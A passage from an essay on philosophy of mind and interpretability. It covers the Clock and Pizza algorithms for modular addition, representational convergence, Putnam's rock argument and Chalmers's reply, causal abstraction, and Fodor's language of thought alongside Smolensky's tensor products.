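In the "Pizza" method, the network finds the point halfway between 10 and 3, measured straight across the clock face. This point lies on the line that runs through the centre from midway between 12 and 1 to midway between 6 and 7. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 1, such as 6 and 7, lies on the same line. Each of the other answers has its own line, and together the lines cut the face into slices. To get the answer, the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

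Both methods give every possible answer c a score, and the network chooses the answer with the highest. For inputs a and b on a 12-hour clock, the scores are

Clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The vertical bars mean that we ignore a minus sign. The formulas are the same except that the Pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. The correct answers to three sums get these scores:

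| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 + 9 = 12 | 1 | 0 |

The Pizza method fails on 3 + 9 because the two numbers are opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which is on every line, so every answer scores 0. On a circle of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still difficult. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues restricted one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. With the circles isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

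### One state or two?

Suppose one network uses the Clock method and another the Pizza method, and both have just computed that 10 + 3 is 1. If we define their state only by the sums that lead to it and the answer that follows, they are in the same state, realised in two ways. The difference between the methods would also pass Shapiro's test, since the Clock method has to multiply its inputs and the Pizza method doesn't. But if we use a table that includes the probability of every output, as Putnam did, the networks are in different states, because their output scores differ.

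The better description depends on what we want to explain. We don't need to know the method to explain why both networks answer 1, but we do need to know it to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong. When we talk about beliefs in everyday life, we usually ignore differences in method. Two people can add 17 and 26 in their heads by different methods and both believe the total is 43.

The more recent *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes Clock and Pizza as versions of a single, more general procedure. It compares this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, different groups of neurons provide rougher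 clues of this kind, and only the right answer fits them all well.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock method doesn't occur naturally in such networks. They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained, one supposedly of each type, and found the same flat disc of midpoints in the first layer of both. They then trained hundreds more and found that the two designs produced almost indistinguishable patterns. But Zhong and colleagues had found that the scores depended more heavily on the distance between the inputs in one of the original networks than in the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean heavy dependence, they measured 0.17 for one and 0.85 for the other. We still have to decide whether the two networks use different methods or one carries out the same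 method better than the other.

Researchers can also mistake one method for two because of the mathematics they use to analyse it. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply on a circle do so by turning multiplication into addition. On a circle of 7, where each number is replaced by its remainder when divided by 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For example, 3² is 9, which leaves 2, and 3³ is 27, which leaves 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we can therefore add the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves 5, as does 2 × 6 = 12. The only reason this had looked like a different, messier procedure from the one used by networks that add is that researchers had analysed it with a tool suited to addition.

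Bechtel and Mundale's objection applies even to tiny networks in which researchers can inspect every weight, because we can't count the ways of doing something until we decide how much detail to include.

### Do different models become more alike?

If large models trained in different ways ended up with similar internal states, functionalists would have a better chance of finding general truths about them. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola argued that as models improve, even image models and language models represent things in increasingly similar ways, because they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

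Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the evidence for the hypothesis came from how researchers measured similarity. Some common measures give higher scores to models that use longer lists of numbers, even if the models are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so they are more likely to produce a good match by chance.

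To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data. When comparing an image model with a language model, for example, we can pair each picture with the wrong caption, calculate the similarity, and repeat many times. Only a score clearly above the shuffled ones is evidence that the models have something in common. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for measures that compare the overall arrangement of the items.

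The convergence remained for measures that compare each item's nearest neighbours. Suppose we take 1,001 items, including "cat", and list the ten others that each model places closest to it. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their lists on average, and Gröger and colleagues found that real models share significantly more than chance predicts. But the models match only in which items are close to one another, not in how close they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, conclude that studies of convergence have reached different conclusions partly because they use different criteria for what counts as the same representation.

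Models may also be alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, while trained models scored 0.612. Gröger and colleagues found this kind of measure unreliable without correction, so the exact figures may not mean much, but they suggest that some of the similarity comes from the transformer design itself. The study also found that models that represent their inputs similarly can reason differently, much as mammals with similar early visual systems behave very differently.

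This matters for belief because a belief's functional role includes what a system infers from it and does about it. Two models might both place parse_date close to other functions that handle dates, while only one concludes from the error message that the function is missing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even a close match between two models' internal structures doesn't show that they represent the same thing, because we still need to explain what gives those structures their content.

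## Why did Putnam give up functionalism, and do his reasons touch neural networks?

In *Representation and Reality*, Putnam (1988) rejected functionalism, which he had helped to found. One reason was that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. Two others concern computation and bear directly on what it means to say that a neural network runs a particular algorithm.

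### One belief, many programs

Putnam had argued that an octopus and a human can both be hungry although their brains differ. He now applied the same reasoning to programs. Two creatures could both believe that it is about to rain, even if one relies on memories of similar skies and the other calculates from air pressure. Like the two vending machines that differed in one reaction, these creatures may have no computational state in common. If so, no single computational state is the belief that it is about to rain.

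A functionalist could reply that the belief is a family of states, one from each program. But we would then need a rule for which states belong to the family. Putnam thought that we decide this by interpreting creatures, using everything we know about what is reasonable to think and do, and he doubted that anyone could reduce such interpretation to a formal rule.

This is a serious problem for Putnam's version of functionalism, but less so for Lewis's, which relies on everyday platitudes about mental states and doesn't specify which program a mind must run. We may need judgement to apply the platitudes, but we also need judgement to decide whether someone is generous, and it can still be true that they are.

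The argument is also no reason to deny that language models have beliefs. If creatures with different programs can share a belief, a model doesn't need to run the same program as a human to have one.

In *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, an essay of the same year, Putnam nevertheless wrote that AI had produced "nothing that sheds any real light on the mind". He recalled a famous researcher who boasted of machines that understood children's stories, though the program had to be rewritten for each new story. He also suspected that human intelligence has no master program, because evolution works like a tinkerer who keeps adding spare parts. He thought the project that deserved the name "artificial intelligence" was building a machine that picks up background knowledge as a child does, by learning a language among people, but that nobody had an interesting idea of how a general learning method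 could do this.

That last complaint is out of date. Language models acquire much background knowledge through one general method, predicting text, and they can answer questions about a story written this morning. But they learn from far more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't show that people learn in the same way. Putnam insisted that he had never claimed to prove AI impossible.

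### How a rock could run any program

Putnam's other argument is a theorem, in the appendix to *Representation and Reality*, that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton without inputs. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, such as a rock.

Take an automaton with two states, A and B, which simply alternates: A, B, A, B. Now watch a rock for four minutes. Light and gravity from its surroundings affect it slightly all the time, so Putnam assumed that it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can therefore give the rock's condition in each minute its own name, from s1 to s4, and define two further states:

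- The rock is in state A if it is in s1 or s3.
- The rock is in state B if it is in s2 or s4.

| Minute | Rock's condition | Automaton's state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s1 | A |
| 2 | s2 | B |
| 3 | s3 | A |
| 4 | s4 | B |

During these four minutes, the rock goes from A to B, back to A, and to B again, as the automaton requires. Putnam also argued that each state causes the next, since the laws of nature and the rock's surroundings determine what the rock does.

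The same trick works for any automaton without inputs. We write down the sequence of states it would go through and label the rock's minutes to match. If we fix everything the coding agent will receive and every random choice it will make, its whole run becomes one sequence of states. With enough labels, the rock goes through that sequence too. If having a belief only required realising the right automaton, the rock would believe that parse_date is missing. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him could be running the word processor WordStar.

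The theorem doesn't cover automata with inputs and outputs, since a rock doesn't produce outputs such as typed replies. For these automata, Putnam claimed that a system realises every automaton that would produce the same outward behaviour. Suppose one machine prints 0 whatever number we give it, while another checks whether the number is prime and then prints 0 anyway. On Putnam's argument, the first machine also realises the second one's program. He concluded that functionalism "would imply behaviorism", the view it was supposed to replace.

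### Chalmers's reply

Some critics object that "s1 or s3" isn't a natural state of a rock. The philosopher David Chalmers didn't rely on this objection, because he saw no objective way to separate natural states from unnatural ones. He objected instead, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), that Putnam had matched only what the rock happened to do. A system that implements an automaton must also be one that would have gone through the right states in other circumstances.

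The rock fails this test in two ways. If a cloud had covered the sun in the second minute, s1 might have led to some condition other than s2, and we have no reason to think that condition would have counted as B. The automaton's table may also include states that didn't occur, such as a state C that leads to D, and nothing in the rock corresponds to these states.

Chalmers then showed that a rock would pass if it had a "clock" and a "dial". A clock is any part that reliably goes through a series of conditions whatever happens around it, and a dial is any part that stays where someone puts it. With the dial at 1, we label the clock's conditions A, B, A, B as before. With the dial at 2, we label them C, D and so on. Every transition in the table is now reliable. Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. They follow a fixed path, while a person would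 have acted differently if the world had been different.

Inputs make the test harder to pass, because the system has to respond correctly to every input it might receive in every state. But a system can still pass trivially if it keeps a record of all its inputs. Each possible input history then leaves it in a different condition, and we can label each condition with whatever state the automaton would have reached after that history. So the machine that always prints 0 would count as testing for primes if it had a recorder and a dial.

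Chalmers therefore added a requirement about parts. Suppose one part of an automaton records whether parse_date is missing, and another records whether the user wants working code or just wants the test to stop failing. A system that implements this automaton must have a separate physical region for each part. If we changed only the second region, the system would have to delete the test instead of writing the function. It would have to respond correctly for every combination of states its parts could be in, which no ordinary rock does, even with a recorder.

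### What the reply leaves open

Chalmers admitted that his definition still lets in some absurd cases. If every part of a system recorded the previous condition of every other part, we could again label the results as we liked. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they would be 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷) times as long. No such system could exist, but Chalmers thought a better definition should exclude it, perhaps by requiring the same causal mechanism behind each kind of transition.

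Under this definition, a single system can also implement several automata at once. Chalmers accepted this, and thought one computer running two sufficiently complex programs might have two minds. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, regards such cases as a threat to the view that implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind.

Others deny that unrealised possibilities can matter. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. This result matters if a system's experiences depend only on what actually happens in it. It is hard to see how cutting a wire that isn't in use could remove a pain. Belief is different, at least on Ryle's account, because it depends on what a believer would do as well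 as what she does.

Chalmers's reply doesn't answer Putnam's argument about different programs. Chalmers also called his reply the easy half of the story, since someone still has to show that the right causal organisation produces a mind.

His requirement of separate regions may also be too strict. An ordinary computer can move a piece of data around its memory while a program runs, so the data has no region of its own. The same difficulty arises for neural networks, which often spread one piece of information over many neurons and use each neuron for several purposes.

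### Mapping a network onto an algorithm

A neural network passes the first part of Chalmers's test much more easily than a rock. Researchers can run it on as many inputs as they like and change its activations to see what happens. To find out whether it follows a particular algorithm, they look for a map between its activations and the algorithm's steps, an approach known as causal abstraction.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested it on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person named, then gives the other name.

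To check whether a language model does this, they ran it on this sentence and on another in which the person named first is the giver. They then replaced the part of the first sentence's activations that supposedly records who the giver is with the same part from the second. If the model follows the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi". The score is the proportion of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

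The information may be spread over many neurons, so the researchers first converted the activations into new coordinates. If h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the two sentences, and φ is the conversion, the altered activations are

h′ = φ⁻¹(first half of φ(h₂), second half of φ(h₁))

The inverse, φ⁻¹, converts back. In most earlier work φ was linear, which here means it rotated the axes. Sutter and colleagues also let φ be a separate neural network, which they trained to make the swaps succeed.

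They proved that if φ can be as complicated as we like, *any* algorithm for a task fits *any* network that performs the task, under fairly mild assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations. Roughly, a complicated enough φ can then identify the inputs and produce activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would give. This resembles Putnam's labelling of the rock, except that these maps also get the swaps right. Chalmers had warned that if an arbitrary map of the whole system may define each part, requiring separate parts adds no constraint.

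The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but the researchers could often find one in practice. They used four sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned the task. With a complicated φ, the algorithm fitted models of every size perfectly even before training, when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task. With a linear φ, the fit for the largest model was close to perfect only after full training.

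In another experiment, the researchers knew in advance which method a small network used, because they had trained it to follow the steps of "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R are yes-or-no facts. "Q and (P or R)" always gives the same answer but has different intermediate steps. With a linear φ, the method the network was trained to use scored perfectly at the layer where it was trained to encode its steps, and the other method scored about 75%. With a complicated φ, the difference almost disappeared.

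### Many explanations of one small network

A simple map doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. We can compute this as "one or the other, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", among other ways.

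The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that might do the job alone. They found 85 that worked perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a simple logical step, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. When they instead started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for parts that matched, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

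The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and nobody has shown that the same happens in models that large. But Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who thinks the problem goes away in larger models should explain why.

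Some of this variety needn't trouble a functionalist. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but functionalists have never cared much about which parts of a system fill a role. The network also matches different algorithms, which is more troubling because it leaves unclear which functional states the network has.

### Which maps are informative?

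Saying that a network performs a certain computation is informative only if the map from the network's states to the computation's states could have failed. The forum post *Caio Petroncini's Shortform* contrasts Putnam's rock with a computer chip, where engineers decide which voltages count as 1 and 0 before anyone runs a program. Researchers usually can't specify a map for a trained network in advance, but they can fit one to some cases and then test it on others without changing it.

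In the main experiment on Pythia, the same names appeared in the sentences used to fit φ and those used to test it. When Sutter and colleagues tested φ on new names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random model, even with a complicated φ. For the trained model, the complicated φ still worked perfectly and the linear one fairly well. The earlier match with the random model had apparently depended on φ learning about particular names.

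Keeping φ linear also helps, but Sutter and colleagues found no principled reason to limit it that way. Networks seem to store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. Even a linear φ sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that φ had partly learned the task itself. So researchers should also test φ on a network with random weights and check whether rival algorithms fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues add that researchers who leave part of a network out of an explanation should have to show that it makes no difference.

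Suppose researchers claim that the coding agent's network has a state that records which function is missing. They could fit their map on programs that lack parse_date and a few other functions, then test it on programs that lack functions with quite different names. They could also check whether the state records only that a test has failed. If their claim holds up, they will have found a state that responds to missing functions and affects what the agent does next. Several algorithms might still fit the rest of the network, but someone who defines belief's role by everyday platitudes doesn't have to choose between them.

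## Why did Fodor hold that thinking needs an inner language?

Fodor thought that a belief's inner structure helps to explain what it causes, and he opened *The Language of Thought* by defending this kind of explanation against Ryle. His account therefore had to cover more of what goes on inside a thinker than one that defines belief by everyday platitudes.

### What makes a clown clever?

Ryle described a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does. The clown's falls are clever because he has rehearsed them and falls on purpose, at the right moment, where the children can see him, and without hurting himself. Ryle thought the spectators admire this visible performance, not a second one hidden in the clown's head. The clown's skill is a disposition, so it isn't an event, in his head or anywhere else.

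Fodor replied that "What makes the clown's clowning clever?" can be two questions. Ryle explained why the performance counts as clever. A psychologist may want to know what causes the clown to fall at the right moment, and might find that he predicts where the children will look. Fodor used the slogan that Wheaties, a breakfast cereal, is the breakfast of champions to illustrate the difference. Wheaties count as the breakfast of champions because a fair number of champions eat them, but their vitamins might still help cause the champions' success. Fodor thought that Ryle's followers rejected inner causes because they assumed these would have to be non-physical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor (1935—2017)* records that he called "confusing mentalism with dualism" their original sin.

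In *Ryle's Regress and Cognitive Science*, Tanney (2009) defends Ryle. If champions eat Wheaties because the manufacturer pays them to, analysing the cereal won't explain why they eat it. Similarly, studying a penny's metal won't explain why it can buy things. Tanney suspects that psychologists make the same mistake when they look inside the skull for the source of rationality.

Her examples show that the standards for clever clowning need not be inside the clown, but they don't show that what causes him to meet those standards is outside him. A stroke could ruin his timing without changing the audience or its standards.

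### Ryle's regress

Ryle's more serious objection was to what he called the intellectualist legend, the view that acting intelligently always means considering a rule and then following it. On this view, a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. But people can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly. Someone about to rescue a drowning man, for example, might think of a recipe instead of a moral principle. If he needs intelligence to pick the relevant rule, and intelligence always requires considering a rule first, he needs another rule for picking rules, another for picking that one, and so on, so he would never get into the water. Applying a rule raises the same problem, since a soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy still has to see how they apply to a particular battle.

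Fodor based his answer on how computers work. A programmer writes instructions in a programming language, and the computer translates them into machine language. Each machine-language instruction corresponds directly to a physical operation. Engineers designed the computer's circuits so that a certain pattern of voltages makes them add, so the computer needs no further rule for adding. Dennett praised this idea in his review of the book, writing that in a computer a command to dig "goes straight to the shovel".

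In the same review, Dennett objected that some beliefs don't seem to involve an inner sentence. A chess programmer had told him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, but the program contained no such instruction. Fodor replied that a system has to represent only what it consults, such as the positions of the pieces, and not every rule its behaviour fits. People likewise follow many rules of logic without having them in mind. So Fodor would deny that the program has this belief in his sense, while Dennett would say it does, because attributing the belief helps an opponent plan her game.

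Fodor's answer shows that inner rules need not lead to a regress, but Tanney points out that it gives us no reason to think such rules exist. If explanation can stop at operations that a machine's construction guarantees, it could also stop one step earlier. We could say that people can naturally learn English through training and practice, without an inner language.

### Deciding and learning

Fodor thought that the best psychological theories of his time already required an inner language, because they treated thinking as computation and computation requires representations: "No representations, no computations". On his model of decision-making, someone works out which actions are open to her, predicts the likely consequences of each, ranks those consequences, and chooses using the ranking and the probabilities. To do this, she has to represent possible actions and consequences, many of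 which will never happen.

Tanney replies that people often act sensibly without deliberating, and can deliberate foolishly, so deliberation isn't what makes an action rational. Fodor accepted this as a point about what "rational" means. He claimed only that some process like deliberation causes human beings to act rationally, when they do. But then he needs evidence that the process occurs, and a model that seems natural for someone choosing a job may not fit someone catching a falling glass.

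Fodor also argued from how children learn language. He held that a child learns the word "cat" by forming and testing the hypothesis that it applies to cats. She can't form the hypothesis in English, which she hasn't learned yet, so she must use another language. If she had learned that language in the same way, she would have needed a third one. Fodor concluded that the inner language is innate.

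The argument notoriously implies that even the concept of a carburettor is innate, because an adult would need an inner word for carburettors before learning "carburettor", just as a child needs one for cats before learning "cat". By "innate" Fodor meant only "unlearned". He held that experience gives us most of our concepts, including this one, but not through learning. Most critics reply that people can learn without testing hypotheses. The psychologist Susan Carey, for example, has argued that children use analogy and induction to build concepts they could not previously express. Language models are relevant too, because training adjusts their weights gradually and doesn't require them to state a hypothesis about any word. But Fodor could have questioned whether such a model has acquired the concept or only the use of the word.

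### The hypothesis in parts

Fodor hypothesized that believing, wanting and intending are relations to inner sentences with reusable parts, and that mental processes respond to the syntax, or form, of these sentences, not to their meaning.

A sentence is in someone's "belief box" if her mind uses it as a premise for further conclusions and as a guide to getting what she wants. Suppose a coding agent has an inner sentence meaning that the function parse_date is missing. If the sentence is in its belief box and the agent wants working code, it will write the function. A malicious agent might have the same sentence in its desire box and delete the function to make the sentence true.

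Fodor thought that both a human mental state and what it represents have parts. A car could have a single warning light that means "the engine is hot and the oil is low", with no part of the light standing for the engine or the oil alone. But in Fodor's view, when someone intends to fetch the juice and sit down, the sentence in her intention box contains the one that would be there if she intended only to fetch the juice.

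The claim about syntax explains how a physical process can follow the rules of good reasoning. Suppose a machine obeys the rule "when you have a sentence of the form A & B, write A". It only has to detect the shape of "&". If "&" means "and", the rule never leads from a truth to a falsehood. If "&" meant "or", the machine would behave the same way, but when it was snowing and not raining, it would go from the truth "it is raining & it is snowing" to the falsehood "it is raining". So designers can make a machine reason well by matching its rules to what its symbols mean, although the machine responds only to their form. Fodor thought evolution had given us minds that work this way.

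One worry is that meaning then seems to make no difference. If someone intends to walk to the grocery store, where she goes surely depends on her intention being about the grocery store and not the post office. Fodor thought he could accommodate this with a theory of what gives inner words their content, but many philosophers were unconvinced. Some of them think computation can respond to meaning as well as form, which is compatible with the mind having inner sentences.

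### Productivity, systematicity and inference

The best-known arguments for the hypothesis start from what people can think. One develops Block and Fodor's point that there is no limit to the number of things a person could believe. Anyone who can think that Mary gave the test tube to John's daughter can also think that she gave it to John's daughter's daughter, and so on. Philosophers call this ability productivity. Fodor explained it by proposing that people think with a finite stock of inner words and rules for combining them.

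Sceptics reply that nobody ever thinks infinitely many thoughts, so there is no infinite ability to explain. But much the same argument works for a finite number of thoughts. With 100 names and 20 verbs such as "loves" and "fears", we can form 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 sentences like "John loves Mary". Learning 120 words and one rule for combining them is much easier than learning 200,000 thoughts separately.

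The argument from systematicity, which doesn't rely on any claim about infinity, starts from the observation that we don't meet people who can think that John loves Mary but can't think that Mary loves John. Fodor contrasted this with memorising whole sentences from a tourist's phrasebook, where someone can easily learn one sentence and not the other. If thoughts consist of inner words, we can explain the difference, because anyone who has the words and the rule for one thought has what she needs for the other.

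Inference shows a similar pattern. Someone who can conclude that it is cold from "it is cold and wet" can also conclude that the shop is open from "the shop is open and empty". On Fodor's account, she uses the same operation both times, which detaches one half of an "and" sentence whatever the sentence is about. Terence Horgan and John Tienson objected that people break the rules of logic more often than we would expect on this account. Fodor could blame many of these errors on limits of memory and attention, but the more errors he explains this way, the less the argument from inference supports his view.

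Critics have other explanations of systematicity. The philosopher Andy Clark suggested that it follows from how we ascribe thoughts. If someone couldn't make sense of "Mary loves John", we wouldn't say she had the thought that John loves Mary. Ryle could have accepted this, since on his view a thought is part of a wider pattern of abilities. But Clark's suggestion doesn't explain how people come to have the pattern. Similarly, we call something a vending machine only if it gives out goods for money, but that doesn't explain how the machine does so.

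Another objection is that other representations, such as maps, also have reusable parts. If you can use pins on a map to show John north of Mary, you can also show Mary north of John. To defend inner sentences in particular, Fodor needs examples of thoughts that maps can't express, such as "if John doesn't come, either Mary will sing or we will cancel the concert". No ordinary arrangement of pins means "not" or "if". Fodor himself suggested that people also think with images, so his arguments are best taken as showing that some human thought resembles language.

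### The dilemma for neural networks

In the 1980s many researchers turned to connectionism, which explains thinking by means of neural networks. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that connectionists faced a dilemma:

1. Human thought is systematic, and this is a psychological law, not an accident.
2. Only representations with meaningful, reusable parts can explain the law.
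3. If a network lacks such representations, it can't explain systematicity.
4. If it has them, it shows only how a brain implements a language of thought.

Fodor and Pylyshyn didn't object to networks as accounts of the brain's wiring. Connectionists agreed that a network can carry out the operations of an ordinary computer, so finding a network of neurons wouldn't show how people think, just as finding transistors in a laptop wouldn't show which program it is running.

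They also accepted that someone could build a systematic network. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, though, someone could just as easily build one that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John. So even if the human brain is a network, that doesn't explain why people can always think both.

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out that the same is true of systems with inner sentences. If their rules allowed "John" only as the subject of a verb, they could form "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". To explain the law, Fodor has to assume that human inner language has no such restriction. This is plausible, but a connectionist can make a similar assumption about how evolution or learning shapes networks.

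### Smolensky's reply in numbers

Paul Smolensky, then at the University of Colorado, tried to escape the dilemma by showing how a network could represent structure without containing sentences. Suppose a network represents John by the activations (1, 0) and Mary by (0, 1). If we represent "John loves Mary" by adding the two, we get (1, 1). We get the same sum for "Mary loves John", so the sum doesn't show who loves whom.

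In 1990 Smolensky, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, set out a general solution, which is to give each role a list of numbers too. Let the lover's role be (1, 0) and the loved one's be (0, 1). We multiply each number for the person by each number for the role, and arrange the results in a grid with a row for each of the person's numbers and a column for each of the role's. Mathematicians call this a tensor product. We then add the two grids together. In this table, a slash separates the rows of a grid:

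| | John loves Mary | Mary loves John |
|---|---|---|
| The lover | [1 0 / 0 0] | [0 0 / 1 0] |
| The loved one | [0 0 / 0 1] | [0 1 / 0 0] |
| Sum | [1 0 / 0 1] | [0 1 / 1 0] |

The sums now differ. The first column of each sum gives the lover, which is (1, 0), or John, in one case and (0, 1), or Mary, in the other. We can include the verb in the same way by giving it its own role.

In this simple version, each unit in the network stands for one person in one role, so it is easy to see John and Mary as separate parts. The method also works when every unit helps to represent everything. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and let the lover's role also be (1, 1) and the loved one's (1, −1). "John loves Mary" is then

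[1 1 / 1 1] + [1 −1 / −1 1] = [2 0 / 0 2]

and "Mary loves John" is

[1 1 / −1 −1] + [1 −1 / 1 −1] = [2 0 / 0 −2]

We can still recover the lover. In each row, we multiply each number by the matching number in the lover's role, add the products and halve the total. For [2 0 / 0 2] this gives (1, 1), which is John.

### Fodor's rejoinder

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that these are not parts in the sense they had in mind. Whenever someone writes the sentence "John loves Mary", she also writes the word "John". But when the network's activations are [2 0 / 0 2], the pattern for John as lover, [1 1 / 1 1], doesn't occur among them. We can calculate that pattern, but it can't cause anything if it doesn't occur. Fodor's explanation of inference relied on operations that respond to the parts of a sentence, so he and McLaughlin thought Smolensky had no alternative explanation.

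A network can do more with the whole grid than this reply implies. Changing the sign of the second column turns [2 0 / 0 2], "John loves Mary", into [2 0 / 0 −2], "Mary loves John". The same change swaps the lover and the loved one for any two people, because it turns the numbers for each role into those for the other. So one mechanical operation can respond to the structure of a thought without first separating its parts. Chalmers and others argued in the 1990s that networks can learn such operations.

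Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that the mathematics doesn't require a network to have such an operation, or guarantee that a network able to form the first grid can also form the second. Smolensky's method shows how a network could be systematic, but it doesn't explain why every human mind is. However, Aizawa's objection leaves Fodor's own theory in a similar position.

The philosopher Murat Aydede suggested that Smolensky's networks may have a language of thought after all. On his view, writing words side by side is one physical way to give a sentence parts, and adding grids is another. Putnam similarly held that different materials can fill the role of hunger. If Aydede is right, someone can accept inner sentences without expecting to find separate words lined up in the brain or in a network's activations.

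### Is there a language of thought in the human brain?

In "The Best Game in Town" (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argued that evidence for the hypothesis has grown since Fodor's time. They described six marks of a language of thought:

- **Discrete constituents:** a representation has separate parts, so a thinker can lose or change one and keep the others.
- **Role-filler independence:** "John" means the same whether John loves or is loved.
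- **Predicate-argument structure:** the representation applies a property or relation to particular things.
- **Logical operators:** it can include equivalents of "not", "or" and "if".
- **Inferential promiscuity:** the thinker can use it in many different inferences.
- **Abstract content:** it can represent something without representing how that thing looks or sounds.

They claim that the six marks tend to occur together, in perception as well as in reasoning, and that a language of thought would explain why. They don't require a representation to have all six.

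Some of the evidence comes from studies of memory. In 2011 Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez found that people who forget an object's colour often still remember its orientation, and vice versa. We would expect this if the mind stores the features as separate parts, but not if it stores something like a photograph that fades as a whole. But a simple list of features would also have separate parts, so the finding supports the first mark much more than it supports an inner language.

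Logical reasoning in infants would be stronger evidence. In a 2018 study, Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues showed babies two objects with identical tops. Behind a screen, a cup scooped up one of them, so that only the object's top was visible, and then the other object came into view. Babies of 12 and 19 months looked longer if the cup turned out to hold the wrong object, as if they had reasoned "it was this one or that one, and it isn't that one". But they may only have kept track of two objects and noticed where one was.

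In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), Piccinini argues that brain research rules out the classical version of the hypothesis, which he attributes to Fodor. The classical version requires digital symbols. A digit, in his sense, is a state of one of a finite number of types, which the system can reliably tell apart and arrange in a definite order, as a computer does with 0s and 1s. He thinks neural signals are typically graded, so differences of degree affect how the brain processes them.

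Brains sort things into categories, as when we hear a sound as either "b" or "p", but Piccinini denies that this requires digits. He argues that language doesn't require them either, since people can read cursive handwriting even though it has no sharp gaps between letters. He therefore defends a nonclassical language of thought, in which some neural representations have some of the structure of natural language but ordinary, graded neural processes operate on them.

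Fodor's followers can reply that evidence about neurons concerns only how the brain implements thinking. Piccinini answers that a system can run an algorithm only if its components can carry out the steps, so facts about those components can rule an algorithm out. He is right, but a system can be digital even if its components vary continuously. The voltages in a computer chip do, and the chip counts as digital because its circuits treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Piccinini's case depends on whether groups of neurons do anything similar when people reason. In a 2005 letter to Piccinini, Fodor had already agreed that neural processes don't seem to be digital, but he concluded from this that they are not computations.

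None of the six marks mentions digits, so Quilty-Dunn and colleagues could accept much of what Piccinini says about neurons. They disagree more clearly about who has a language of thought. Piccinini finds good evidence only for one closely tied to natural language, and so to humans, while Quilty-Dunn and colleagues extend the hypothesis to infants and other animals.

A 2016 study by Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey gives some support to the narrower view. They hid a sticker in one cup of each of two pairs, then showed children that one of the four cups was empty. The other cup in that pair was now certain to contain a sticker. Three-year-olds tended to choose it, but children of two and a half did not. The younger children may have lacked the thought "A or B", or they may have had trouble keeping track of four cups at once.

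## Do neural networks combine ideas as Fodor said a mind must?

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a neural network either can't explain why thought is systematic or merely implements a language of thought. They had only small networks to consider. Researchers have since trained much larger ones, tested how well they recombine what they have learned, and examined how some of them do it.

### Learning to jump

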